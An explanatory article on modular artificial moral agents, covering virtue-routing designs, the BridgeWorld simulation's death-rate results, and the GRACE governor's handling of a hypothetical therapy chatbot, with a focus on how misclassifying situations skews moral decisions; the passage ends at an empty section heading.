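# Modular artificial moral agents and the misclassification of situations

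## Artificial moral agents and ethical modules

An artificial moral agent is a software system or robot designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. The field that tries to build such systems is called machine ethics, and it draws on computer science and moral philosophy. Its usual examples are machines that act around people without anyone controlling them, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots, care-home robots, and chatbots that give personal advice. Many proposed designs are modular, meaning that engineers build the system from components that each have their own input, output and job, and can be tested or replaced separately. In some of these designs, the machine has to classify a situation before any moral component can deal with it, a step that people rarely notice in their own moral decisions. The machine can make mistakes in this classification.

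### What makes an agent a moral one

The definition does not imply that a machine can deserve blame. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a demanding use of the term, in which an artificial moral agent would have rights and responsibilities, from a looser use that borrows the word "agent" from software engineering, where questions of responsibility do not come up. There may at present be no artificial moral agents in the demanding sense. The looser sense is enough for people who build these systems. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, made it a principal goal of the field to design artificial agents that "act as if they are moral agents". Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, take the same approach, explicitly to bypass the philosophical dispute.

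The philosopher James Moor published a four-level scale of ethical agents in 2006. The lowest level covers machines that merely have ethical effects, such as robot jockeys. The second covers machines with safety built into their construction, such as an autopilot. The third covers "explicit" ethical agents, which process moral considerations as such, for instance by estimating the utility of their options. A normal adult human is at the top. Artificial moral agents in the looser sense belong roughly at the explicit level, but its boundary is not sharp. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, count their proposed learning agents as explicit but concede that Moor would probably have put them one level lower.

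Definitions of an artificial moral agent also differ in how much reasoning they require. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) quotes a broad definition from an earlier review, covering any program or robot capable of moral behaviour "or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) requires an agent that can reason about obligation and prohibition and guide its actions by the result. A network that has only learned to act courageously might not meet this stricter definition. The broad definition is more useful here because some modular designs contain no explicit reasoning about duties.

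### Where the moral guidance comes from

The subtitle of Allen, Smit and Wallach's paper names the three approaches by which the field still sorts its designs: top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

In a top-down design, people write moral principles into the system, and the system works out what those principles require in each case. Anyone can read and check the principles. But as Jahn and colleagues point out, someone must first supply rules that capture the moral complexity of the setting, and that is nearly impossible for a general-purpose system.

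In a bottom-up design, the system learns from examples or feedback. The best-known case is Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgements. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Delphi predicts such judgements more accurately than standard models do, though Jahn and colleagues add that it showed systematic biases. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports another common complaint, that such models offer no transparent justification for their verdicts. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* discusses the philosophical objection that a record of what people judge does not by itself establish how anyone ought to act.

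Hybrid designs start with a fixed moral framework and adapt it through learning. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* reports the criticism that some hybrids combine the rigidity of rules with the opacity of learning, but Jahn and colleagues cite work in which adding symbolic moral reasoning to Delphi made it more consistent and harder to fool. Both can be true because the criticism concerns hybrids that lack an explicit ethical theory.

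The content of the guidance is a separate design choice. A rule-based (deontological) design judges an action by whether it conforms to a rule, and a consequentialist design judges it by its expected results. A virtue-based design is guided by what a person of good character, such as someone honest, brave or kind, would do in the circumstances. Stenseke observes that rules translate easily into if-then statements and consequences into quantities for a program to maximise, but character has no such obvious counterpart in code. This probably explains why none of the more than fifty implementations in a survey he cites focused mainly on virtue ethics.

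### Classifiers, neural networks and rewards

Three pieces of machine learning recur in modular designs, and none of them needs much mathematics.

A classifier takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. For example, an email filter labels messages as spam or not spam. A classifier typically computes a score for every label and returns the highest-scoring label. The usual way to make one is supervised learning, in which people label many examples by hand and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels mostly agree with theirs. A basic classifier gives every input a label from its list, however odd the input is.

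A neural network is a common way to build a classifier, among other things. It consists of many simple numerical units, usually in layers, where each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes a result on. The simplest unit, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero:

f(x) = 1 if w · x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

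Suppose a designer wants one such unit to signal when a resident needs comfort. It has two inputs, crying and a raised voice (each 1 if present and 0 if absent), with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.5. Crying alone gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the unit outputs 1. A raised voice alone gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it outputs 0. Training adjusts the two weights and the bias until the outputs match the labelled examples. With only three numbers, an engineer can see exactly why the unit gave its output. Modern networks have so many that nobody can find the reason just by looking at the weights.

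A reinforcement learning system learns without being shown correct answers. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions which brought more reward become more likely in similar circumstances. The result is a policy, a mapping from the state the system is in to the action it takes. The system learns from the reward how well its action went, but not which action would have been best or whether it had misread the situation. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, also notes that a designer who teaches ethics by assigning numbers to outcomes has more or less adopted consequentialism.

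### Two things that "modular" can mean

People use the word "modular" for two arrangements that have surprisingly little in common.

A routed design divides morality by kind of situation and gives each kind its own module. A router first classifies the situation, then chooses the module to handle it. Stenseke, for example, proposes a separate network for each virtue, such as courage or honesty, with another network acting as the router by identifying which virtue a situation calls for.

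In a separated design, a single module handles all the moral reasoning, apart from the component that pursues the task. Ethical governors, which check or restrict the actions another component proposes, are designs of this kind. Dargasz's delivery robot is another example. It has to carry a package across a narrow bridge where it may meet people, and people sometimes fall into the river and will drown unless the robot gets them out. The task component learns an efficient route, while an ethics module looks for morally relevant facts and derives obligations from them. If someone is on the bridge, the robot must not push them, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them.

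Dargasz's design and a routed one differ when one person is on the bridge and another is in the water. Dargasz's reasoning unit can take both facts into account, and if the robot cannot satisfy both obligations, it follows a priority order learned from human feedback. She suggests that pushing someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person could arguably be justified. A routed robot might instead have a rescue module and a do-not-push module. If its router sends the whole case to one of them, the other obligation is left out of the calculation, and one duty takes precedence without anyone having ranked the two.

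A machine can be modular in both ways. Dargasz's ethics module passes work to specialised components, one that blocks forbidden moves and another that has learned to carry out rescues. But it first works out what the robot owes to whom, so the components divide the work of fulfilling a duty. A routed design divides the work before anything has identified the duty.

The alternative to both is a single undivided system, in which one policy leads from the machine's internal state to its action and has absorbed both moral and practical considerations. Jahn and colleagues call such systems "normatively monolithic". They object that the mixture hides how a decision was made, which leaves people little to contest or correct, and that it prevents separate testing of the moral part. These objections are reasonable, but the case for separation so far rests on argument, worked scenarios and two proof-of-concept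 implementations, and has not yet been evaluated empirically. An undivided system has the advantage of not relying on an explicit label for the situation, which could be wrong. It can still overlook what matters, and an engineer could not trace that oversight to a particular part of the system.

Stenseke offers some support for the other side, since he thinks moral competence depends on ordinary competence. A car with faulty brakes, for example, cannot avoid certain collisions however good its control system. He also opposes putting one "generic moral module" into machines across all domains, because a companion robot and a self-driving car face different problems and need different virtues. This objection is strong against a module that a manufacturer builds once and installs everywhere, but much weaker against the kind Dargasz and Jahn and colleagues have in mind, which people correct case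 by case in the setting where the machine works.

### A question in a care home

A hypothetical care-home robot has a router and three moral modules. The honesty module handles requests for information, the compassion module handles distress, and the protection module handles physical danger. A resident with dementia asks the robot where her husband is. He died some years ago, and his death is in the robot's records, but she does not remember it.

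The robot is hypothetical, but carers regularly face the same question. For *Care That Matters*, Staller, Hillborg and colleagues (2026) shadowed ten assistant nurses for 70 hours in two Swedish nursing homes. On one occasion, a confused resident whose husband had died several years earlier had dressed up and wanted to leave the building. She asked where he was, and the nurse said he was at the cottage with her son. The family did not want her to know that he had died.

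All three of the robot's labels fit that scene. She has asked for a fact, she is confused and may well be upset, and she is on her way out in northern Sweden, during a study that ran from February to April.

It is also not obvious which label should take priority. *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia* notes that the resident has a right to information, and that honouring it treats her as an autonomous person, but she may forget the news of her husband's death, ask again, and go through it over and over. Moral theories are divided too. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia* explains that Kant's position rules out the lie under any circumstances, while a utilitarian can defend it if it serves her interests. In practice a great many carers lie, and *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* reports that professional staff admit to it even where it breaches their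 codes of practice. Staller and colleagues concluded that the false stories left residents more disoriented and made their symptoms worse. Their study relied on one observer in two homes, so it can't establish cause and effect, but it should at least cast doubt on the assumption that a comforting falsehood is the compassionate choice.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave 169 participants a story about Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks her home-care robot when her husband Steven will be back. Steven died about three years earlier, but the robot replies that he will be home soon. Participants rated the robot's behaviour from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). The average was +22.7, but ratings varied very widely (standard deviation 59.4), and 93 of the 169 called the behaviour deceptive. When asked how one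 might justify it, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing Maria's feelings.

On average, people mildly approved, and those who gave one of the common justifications treated the case as one about Maria's wellbeing. But they did not have to classify the situation themselves, because they had read that Steven was dead, that Maria could not remember it, and that mentioning it might bring back painful memories. A robot in a corridor gets a spoken question, a face, and perhaps a heart rate, and has to work out for itself that a request for information also concerns the person's wellbeing.

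If the router returns "request for information", the honesty module takes over, and its options might range from stating the death bluntly to telling her gently with a nurse present. If it returns "distress", the compassion module might offer company, ask her to talk about him, or suggest coffee, as the Swedish nurses often did. If it returns "danger", the protection module might alert staff and stay between her and the exit. Each module may choose well among its own options.

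A little notation makes the consequence exact. Let x be the situation, r(x) the label the router gives it, and m with a subscript the module for that label. The robot's action is then

a = m<sub>r(x)</sub>(x).

Suppose that every response the honesty module can produce tells the widow that her husband is dead, and that no response from the other two modules does. Then whether she learns of his death tonight depends only on r(x), the classifier's choice of module. The chosen module settles the wording and tone. Kant and the utilitarians disagree about whether to tell her, as do families and nurses, but the classifier settles the question before any module runs, and it was trained only to match scenes to labels. The people who labelled those scenes may never have thought they were deciding whether to tell a widow the truth.

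The argument depends on this supposition. A designer could let the compassion module disclose the death when that seems kindest, or let the honesty module hold back when the resident is crying, and the label would then matter less. But each such allowance gives one module some of another's concerns. With enough of them, every module has to weigh truth, grief and safety together, leaving little for the router to divide.

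## Sending each situation to a virtue module

The care-home robot is hypothetical, but its router and modules follow the design that Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, published in 2021. The design covers the steps from the agent's first reading of a situation to what it learns from the result, and nearly all of them depend on which virtue the agent chose at the start.

### The architecture step by step

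Information from the environment first reaches the input parsing network, which is the router. It has to determine whether the situation calls for moral action and, if so, which virtue applies. Developers would train it by supervised learning. If a situation calls for no action, the agent may still learn by watching.

The router sends the input to one virtue network, which selects the action. In the simplest case, the network is a single perceptron, like the unit that signalled when a resident needs comfort, and an output of 1 might mean "save" and 0 "don't save". Stenseke borrows Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a mean between two vices, so courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. In a perceptron, the weights and the bias set that balance. Suppose a courage unit has no bias and two inputs between 0 and 1: the danger to the other person, with a weight of 0.5, and the risk to the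 agent, with a weight of −0.8. If the danger is 1 and the risk is 0.7, the total is 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06, so the output is 0 and the agent doesn't attempt the rescue. With a weight of −0.1 on risk, it would attempt any rescue at that level of danger, and with a weight of −3, hardly any. For choices among many actions, or for inputs that one threshold can't separate, Stenseke replaces the perceptron with a network of several layers.

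Designers can also fix some weights permanently, which Stenseke recommends where they already know the right response to an input. This only partly answers the criticism in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) that virtue designs relying only on learning and habit lose consistency and predictability, because learning agents are attractive mainly for their ability to handle cases where nobody could write down the right response in advance.

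After the agent has acted, a second classifier, the outcome network, classifies the outcome and passes the classification to the eudaimonic reward system. Developers would train this network on labelled examples too, such as reactions marked "praise" or "blame". Eudaimonia is Aristotle's word for flourishing, and Stenseke uses it for whatever good the designers want the agent to increase. He calls the kind of good the e-type and the amount the agent has attained the e-value. The e-type could be praise from others or food given away, as long as the agent can measure it and affect it through its actions. Stenseke leaves the choice to the developers and admits that it's a strong assumption that moral goods come in measurable quantities.

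Finally, the learning system adjusts the virtue that produced the action, with the change in e-value as the reward.

Stenseke illustrates the cycle with an agent that meets another agent in need of help. The router labels the situation as one for courage and sends it to the courage network, which assesses the risk. Suppose the courage network is the perceptron above, so the agent stays put, and bystanders blame it for this. The outcome network classifies their reaction as blame, the e-value falls, and the learning system sends negative reinforcement to the courage network. If this moves the weight on risk from −0.8 to −0.7, the total for the same situation becomes 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01, so the agent helps next time.

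Nothing in this cycle checks whether courage was the right label. The reinforcement goes to whichever network the router chose, even if a different one should have handled the case, though Stenseke mentions that very strong feedback could also be used to correct the router.

The agent can also learn from others. If it sees another agent's action increase a good that it recognises, it can reinforce the same action in itself. It can also adopt another agent as a moral exemplar if both have the same e-type and the other has a higher e-value. It then copies the exemplar's network weights if it has access to them, or imitates its behaviour if it doesn't. These conditions work best between machines, since people don't have a formally defined e-type. A high e-value might also be due to luck, and Stenseke suggests further conditions to rule that out. But neither condition requires the shared e-type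 to be a good one, so an agent whose goal is to hoard food can adopt a more successful hoarder as its exemplar.

Unlike some earlier proposals, Stenseke's design does not rely on exemplars alone, because people disagree about who is virtuous and because defining virtues as the traits of virtuous people is circular. A reward gives the agent an independent standard, but it also invites the objection that the design is simply "consequentialism with an extra layer". Stenseke replies that outcomes drive the learning, while the agent's dispositions produce its actions. This distinction holds when the agent acts, because the courage network reacts to the situation without forecasting and adding up results. But the reward still determines what the network learns to do, so a network labelled "courage" will learn cowardice if cowardice earns more reward. Vishwanath and colleagues think that virtuous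 behaviour needs some motivation besides the reward function.

### When two virtues disagree

The router picks one virtue, but many situations call for more than one. In Stenseke's example, an agent has reason to stay silent out of compassion, but also to tell a painful truth out of honesty. He calls this the conflict problem and offers four answers.

One way to resolve a conflict between dispositions is to compare their strengths and let the stronger one win. For example, an agent with a fairness weight of 0.6 and a selfishness weight of 0.4 gives food to a beggar. This case is easy because fairness is a virtue and selfishness a vice, and hardly anyone thinks the vice ought to win. A conflict between two virtues, such as honesty and compassion, is harder. If their weights are fixed parts of the agent's character, the same virtue wins every time. If the weights vary with the situation, both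 networks have to process the input, but in the basic architecture the router sends it to only one. The two numbers would also need a common scale, which networks trained on different cases would not necessarily share. A high score from the honesty network might only mean that its rewards in training were larger.

A fixed hierarchy avoids the problem of scale, because someone ranks the virtues once and anyone can check the ranking. But the same ranking applies to the widow who asks for her husband and to a resident who asks whether she has missed her heart tablets. If compassion ranks first, both may get a comforting answer, even if the resident has missed her tablets. Ranking honesty first means telling the widow that her husband is dead every time she asks for him.

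Stenseke's third option, a learned mapping, can tell those two cases apart. Developers label many scenarios with the virtue that should handle each one, then train the router to reproduce the labels. He compares this to an object recognition network, which predicts the most likely object in an image. But a photograph of a dog and a cat contains both animals, and the label "dog" leaves out the cat. The omission matters more in a routed agent, because the labeller has resolved a conflict by choosing one virtue, as with the widow's question. This could be a good way to resolve it, if the labeller understands what the label will do.

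The last option is a hybrid virtue, a single network that handles the aspects of a situation that belong to different virtues. A hybrid of honesty and compassion could search for a reply that is both true and kind, which the other options don't do. It would be the obvious choice in the widow's case, but it scales badly.

Five virtues make 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more, while ten virtues make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations. Designers would presumably build only the hybrids they expect to need, so an unexpected conflict would still go to a single virtue.

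Stenseke concludes that the conflict problem raises no serious concerns because there are many practical ways to resolve it. All four answers produce an action, but he tests none of them, and producing an action is much easier than producing the right one. He is right that rules and utilities can also conflict, so the problem isn't specific to virtue ethics. Later in the paper, he lists technical solutions to the conflict problem as future work, which seems more accurate.

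### BridgeWorld

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) built part of the design as working software. As far as he knew, it was the first implementation of artificial moral agents to focus solely on virtue ethics.

The simulation, BridgeWorld, has 100 agents living on a central island. Bridges connect this island to four others, and food grows on only one of the four at a time. Each day, every agent crosses to an island, collects 1.25 units of food if it has picked the right one, returns home and eats 1 unit. An agent with less than 1 unit at mealtime starves. The food moves every four days. An agent that knows where the food is gains a quarter of a unit a day. An agent that guesses finds food on average one day in four, which gives it about 0.31 units a day before eating. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into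 the water.

The agents face three dilemmas, each beginning with a request from another agent. One virtue governs each response, and its value runs from −1 to +1.

| Request | Virtue | −1 means | +1 means | Rule for the agent that receives the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking where the food is | Honesty | Deceitful | Truthful | Tells the truth if honesty > 0 and it knows the location; lies if honesty < 0 |
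| Calling for help from the water | Courage | Cowardly | Reckless | Attempts a rescue if courage > stream level |
| Begging for food | Generosity | Selfish | Selfless | Gives 1.25 units if generosity > 0; otherwise ignores the request |

For each fallen agent, the simulation sets the stream level to a random number between −1 and +1. When another agent attempts a rescue, the simulation draws a second number from the same range. Both agents survive if this number is higher than the stream level and drown if it is lower. The generosity rule does not depend on how much food the giver has left, so a generous agent can give away its last meal.

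Each of these virtues is a perceptron reduced to a single adjustable number. After each response, the learning system raises or lowers the relevant number by 0.1, depending on the reward. Stenseke compared three reward types. The selfish type rewards an agent for ignoring others who are begging or drowning and punishes it for helping them, but neither rewards nor punishes honesty, since lying doesn't harm the liar. Under the praise/blame type, agents praise those who tell the truth, attempt rescues and share food, and blame those who don't. The selfish/selfless type combines concern for oneself with concern for others. A fourth group of agents received no reward and did not learn.

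Stenseke writes that hungrier and more selfish agents are more likely to beg, but his published formula multiplies hunger by (generosity + 1)/2, which is zero for a completely selfish agent and highest for a completely selfless one. The learning rule, read literally, can also make an agent less courageous after it is praised for a rescue. An agent with a courage of −0.3 will attempt a rescue when the stream level is −0.5. If it is praised, the rule strengthens its existing disposition, which is negative, so its courage drops to −0.4. The software may handle both cases sensibly, but anyone rebuilding the experiment from the paper would have to decide what Stenseke intended.

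The population also evolves. When an agent dies, a new one replaces it. The new agent's virtue values are usually the average of those of two randomly chosen agents, but in 5% of cases they are random. Reckless agents die more often and leave fewer descendants, so the population can become more cautious even if no agent learns.

Stenseke also ran a version of each reward type with exemplars. In these versions, an agent meets another agent at random and copies its virtue values if that agent has the same e-type and a higher e-value. This brought the total to seven conditions, each of which he repeated ten times. Every population had a single reward type and ran for 1,000 iterations, or days.

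### What the death rates mean

Stenseke measured success by the death rate at the end of the 1,000 iterations. For his graphs, he divided total deaths by the number of iterations, and then by 5 to make the curves easier to compare. The reported averages of two or three must be on the same scale. They can't be deaths per day, because about ten agents fall into the water every day and the rescue rules can't save most of them. Multiplying the averages by 5 gives the approximate number of deaths per day among the 100 agents.

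| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Approximate deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 |
| Praise/blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 |

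The selfish/selfless agents did best, with about a quarter fewer deaths than the agents that learned nothing. The selfish agents did worst, as Stenseke expected, because they neither rescued anyone nor shared food. Surprisingly, the praise/blame agents did only slightly better than those that learned nothing. That gap could easily be chance, since there were ten runs of each type and the results varied so much among the populations without learning.

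Stenseke's explanation is that praise encourages agents to sacrifice themselves, and the arithmetic of rescue supports him. Assume that the random numbers are evenly spread between −1 and +1, and that all agents have the same courage, c. A successful rescue saves one life and a failed one costs an extra life. Averaged over all stream levels, the net number of lives saved per call for help is then

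(1 − c²)/4.

This is greatest at c = 0, where rescuers save a net quarter of a life per call, and falls to zero at both extremes, because total cowards save nobody and totally reckless agents lose as many rescuers as they save victims. So Aristotle's mean is the best policy for rescues from the water in BridgeWorld, but agents receive praise for every attempt, even a hopeless one, and this pushes their courage above the mean. In the run that Stenseke plotted, evolution alone brought the agents that could not learn to an average courage of −0.45, which by the formula gives them about four fifths of the greatest possible net benefit from rescues.

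By the same calculation, if ten agents fall in each day and rescues save at most a net quarter of them, drowning alone kills a minimum of about 7.5 agents a day. The best agents came within two deaths a day of that minimum, so they had little room for improvement.

Exemplars helped the selfish/selfless agents slightly but made the other two types worse, especially the selfish one. This is probably because agents copy all of the exemplar's virtue values together. The selfish reward has no effect on honesty, so a successful selfish agent may be truthful or deceitful by chance. If it is deceitful, copying can spread its deceit through the population, which would be deadly in a world where food is hard to find. The large variation between runs fits this explanation, but Stenseke didn't test it.

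The death rate is a crude measure of virtue. Stenseke notes that it leaves out equality, freedom, respect and justice, and that an agent inside the simulation couldn't observe it. The experiment does show that a simple reward can train several separate dispositions at once. It also shows that the choice of reward matters a great deal, since populations with the same virtues and rules ranged from 9 to 20 deaths a day.

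Stenseke's experiment doesn't test the router, because the agent making a request in effect supplies the label, and the label is always right. A call for help always goes to courage, a question about food to honesty, and begging to generosity. Stenseke acknowledges that he avoided conflicts between virtues by "only relating one type of input to one particular virtue". He also lists accurate mappings between inputs and virtues among the assumptions that would be much harder to satisfy in the real world.

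Stenseke's formal model has the same gap. It describes the agent as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning in which the agent is given its current state and chooses an action, so there is nothing for a router to work out. He suggests a version in which the agent only has probabilities for the states it might be in, but the BridgeWorld simulation doesn't use it. The simulation could at least measure how much harm routing errors do if it were changed slightly to send one request in ten to the wrong virtue and count the deaths.

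### Later designs

No one appears to have published a virtue-based agent with a trained router since then. The closest work is probably *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people make moral judgements about the allocation of humanitarian aid. It has eight simple scoring models and a learned gate that weights them. But the gate weights them using information about the person judging, not the situation. The model also only predicts judgements and doesn't act on them.

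Stenseke has become more doubtful about the wider project. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), he describes virtue ethics as "relatively elusive" from a computational perspective because it rests on a deeply human picture of a good life. He went further in *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), where he argued that machines lack the resources to justify using normative theory at all, now and in the foreseeable future. But he hasn't dropped the virtue framework, which he presents alongside these criticisms in his thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025).

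Other researchers have tried to build virtue into machines without giving each virtue its own module. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats virtues as dispositions of the agent's whole policy, acquired through practice and social feedback, but it offers a research agenda rather than a single method. In *The Anatomy of moral agency*, Crook and Corneli (2021) propose VirtuosA, an architecture with seven components, including an emotion centre, a reward centre and a store of automatic actions. The components compete to place ideas in a shared working memory, and each component's weight determines its influence.

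In their example, a robot on a construction site discovers that it can earn rewards faster by knocking over another robot and taking its supplies. A mentor robot then demonstrates kindness, and the first robot gradually learns to help. Kindness here is a habit of the whole system, so there is no router that could send a situation to the wrong virtue, but there is also no kindness module for an engineer to test or replace. A component gains weight the more often its ideas lead to action, so a bad habit could become entrenched unless the mentor intervenes in time.

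*Virtue ethics in autonomous agents* (2024), a cognitive science conference paper, represents a virtue as a set of minimum levels for the values relevant to it. A decision is acceptable only if it meets the minimum for every relevant value. In the widow's case, a reply might have to be both honest enough and kind enough. Designers still have to decide which values are relevant to a situation, so the classification problem remains. But several values can apply at once, and if no reply meets every minimum, the conflict is visible and the robot could fetch a nurse.

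## Keeping moral judgement separate from the task

Stenseke's router commits the agent to one virtue before any component has weighed it against the others. Separated designs avoid this by giving all the moral reasoning to one module.

The idea goes back to the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues designed for autonomous weapons in the late 2000s. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the governor was a separate module that checked each proposed use of lethal force against the law of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any action that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. If an action passed, the governor estimated the collateral damage and searched for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least harm to anything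 else. A later governor with the same basic structure monitors interactions between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

A governor of this kind relies on the rest of the system to describe the action it checks. If the targeting system has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier, the governor will check the strike against the rules for troop carriers. More recent designs use much more elaborate logic but have the same weakness.

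### The flattening problem

In January 2026, Jahn and colleagues proposed a governor called GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt), which they intend to work with almost any AI agent, from a robot to a chatbot. They start from a complaint about the standard description of an agent, in which a single policy π turns the agent's internal state b into an action:

a = π(b).

In an undivided system, the policy has to contain what is useful, what is forbidden, and what to do when the two clash. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem, and their objections to undivided systems stem from it. They add that moral limits left implicit in a policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. Their philosophical reason for separation is that agents face several kinds of "ought" (moral, legal, prudential and instrumental) that may not fit into a single decision procedure. Philosophers disagree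 about this, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on it.

GRACE replaces the policy with three steps. If o is the current observation, then

Φ = M(o)

a′ = D(Φ, o)

a = G(a′, Φ, o).

The Moral Module, M, works out Φ, the set of permitted types of action. The Decision-Making Module, D, contains the original agent and proposes an action, a′, that serves the task within those limits. The Guard, G, lets the action through or blocks it. If the action is blocked, the Decision-Making Module must propose another. The Moral Module must reason in explicit logic, but the Decision-Making Module can be any kind of neural network.

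The permitted set contains types of action because moral reasons rarely concern anything more specific. A therapist has a reason to respect a patient's privacy, but not to produce a particular string of words. Jahn and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels. A primitive action is something the agent does directly, such as dialling a number. A macro action is a whole course of conduct, made up of primitive actions and the states they lead to. A macro action type is a description that is true or false of a macro action, such as "reports the risk of self-harm".

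The Moral Module learns from a Moral Advisor, which could be a person, an expert committee or an agreed body of norms. When the agent does something wrong, the Advisor names the action, the type of action it expected instead, and the reason. The reason lets the module apply the correction to other situations where the same fact holds.

### Confidentiality and self-harm

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with TherapAI, a hypothetical therapy chatbot, though they say they don't endorse the premature use of AI in psychotherapy. The Moral Module uses the philosopher John Horty's logic, in which a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The module stores each reason as a default rule, which links a fact to a type of action and holds unless something stronger overrides it.

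| Rule | Fact | Type of action it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Some information about the patient is sensitive | Protect that information |
| Wish | The patient has explicitly expressed a wish | Follow the wish |
| Risk | Harm is foreseeable | Report the risk |

TherapAI starts with the privacy and wish rules, and the wish rule ranks higher. It has to learn the risk rule.

A fact triggers its rule when the module infers that fact from what it has observed. Two rules conflict if the agent can't do what both of them support. One rule defeats another if both are triggered, they conflict, and the first ranks higher. The module then groups the undefeated rules into sets that the agent can follow together, leaving a rule out of a set only if the agent couldn't follow it along with the others there. The permitted types of action are those that these sets support.

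A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The module infers that his location is sensitive information, which triggers the privacy rule. He hasn't expressed a wish, and there is no risk rule yet, so the only permitted type of action is protecting his location. TherapAI can't send help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing, and the Guard confirms that this doesn't disclose any information.

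The Moral Advisor objects that TherapAI should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable. The module adds the risk rule and ranks it above every rule active in the case, in this instance only the privacy rule. If the same message arrived again, it would trigger both rules, which would conflict. The risk rule would take precedence, so reporting would be the only permitted type.

In the next case, the message also includes a plea not to intervene, which triggers all three rules. The risk rule defeats the privacy rule as before, but it also conflicts with the wish rule, and neither of these two rules outranks the other. The module therefore gets two sets, one containing the wish rule and the other the risk rule. TherapAI may either report the danger or respect the patient's wish.

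Jahn and colleagues leave this choice to the Decision-Making Module, which could estimate how serious the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. These are the right things to estimate, but this module pursues the task, so the hardest moral question in the example is left to the component that was supposed to be kept apart from moral judgement. In a similar deadlock, Dargasz's agent picks one of the sets at random. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to call an ambulance.

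The Advisor could settle the matter by ranking the risk rule above the wish rule, but then any foreseeable harm would override any conflicting wish in every later case. If a patient said she was going running on a sprained ankle and asked TherapAI not to tell anyone, TherapAI would have to report her. The Advisor could teach it narrower rules to prevent this, but probably only after it had made several such mistakes.

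The example also has a gap that Jahn and colleagues don't discuss. Once the risk rule defeats the privacy rule, protecting the patient's location is no longer among the permitted types, even if TherapAI reports nothing. The Guard only checks that an action matches at least one permitted type. Read literally, this check would let TherapAI tell a stranger where the patient was going, as long as doing so didn't count as intervening. An implementation could fix this by working out separately which duties still apply under each option.

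### When the module misses the danger

Now suppose that another patient writes: "I've found a home for the cat. I'm walking to the park now." A human therapist who knew this patient might be alarmed. TherapAI has already learned the risk rule and ranks it above privacy, but the message doesn't mention harm. If the module infers only that the park is the patient's location, the steps are:

1. The privacy rule is triggered, but the risk rule is not.
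2. Nothing conflicts with the privacy rule, so nothing defeats it.
3. The only permitted type of action is protecting the location.

The result is the same as before the Advisor's correction, even though every step of the logic is valid. The risk rule's high rank makes no difference because ranks only matter between rules that the facts have triggered. This rule was not triggered, so the reason to intervene is never considered. This is misclassification without a router, since the module's description of the situation leaves out what matters most.

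The other modules can't easily make up for it. The Decision-Making Module also sees the message, and if it contains a capable language model, it may well recognise the danger. But if it proposes to call an ambulance and give the patient's location, the Guard will block the call as a breach of privacy, and the patient would be safer without the Guard. Jahn and colleagues mention that the core agent could be allowed to challenge the Moral Module's reasoning, with the Advisor having the final say, but they don't work out how.

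The Advisor's feedback may not help either. The Advisor would again say that TherapAI should have reported the risk because harm was foreseeable. In the published procedure, the module responds by adding the missing rule and adjusting the ranking, but here it already has the rule and the right ranking. It needs to get better at recognising danger in what patients write, and the worked example has no step for that. An Advisor who saw only the inaction couldn't tell whether the module lacked the rule or the fact, but could find out by checking which facts it had inferred.

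The module can also make the opposite mistake. A patient might write that she is going to her mother's house and that her mother will kill her when she sees the state of the car. If the module takes this literally, the risk rule defeats the privacy rule, and TherapAI has to report a danger that doesn't exist. The more rules a reason outranks, the more damage it can do when the module wrongly infers the fact it depends on. Designers face a trade-off because a cautious system will be quickest to detect the reasons that should rank highest, such as a threat to someone's life.

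Jahn and colleagues describe turning a message into a set of facts only as an update of the module's internal state. For ordinary language, this step would almost certainly need a trained classifier, and deciding whether self-harm is foreseeable is much harder than applying three ranked rules. The module's moral judgements would then still depend on an opaque component. Its ability to consider several facts at once doesn't help if the decisive fact is missing.

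### Whether an action counts as the permitted type

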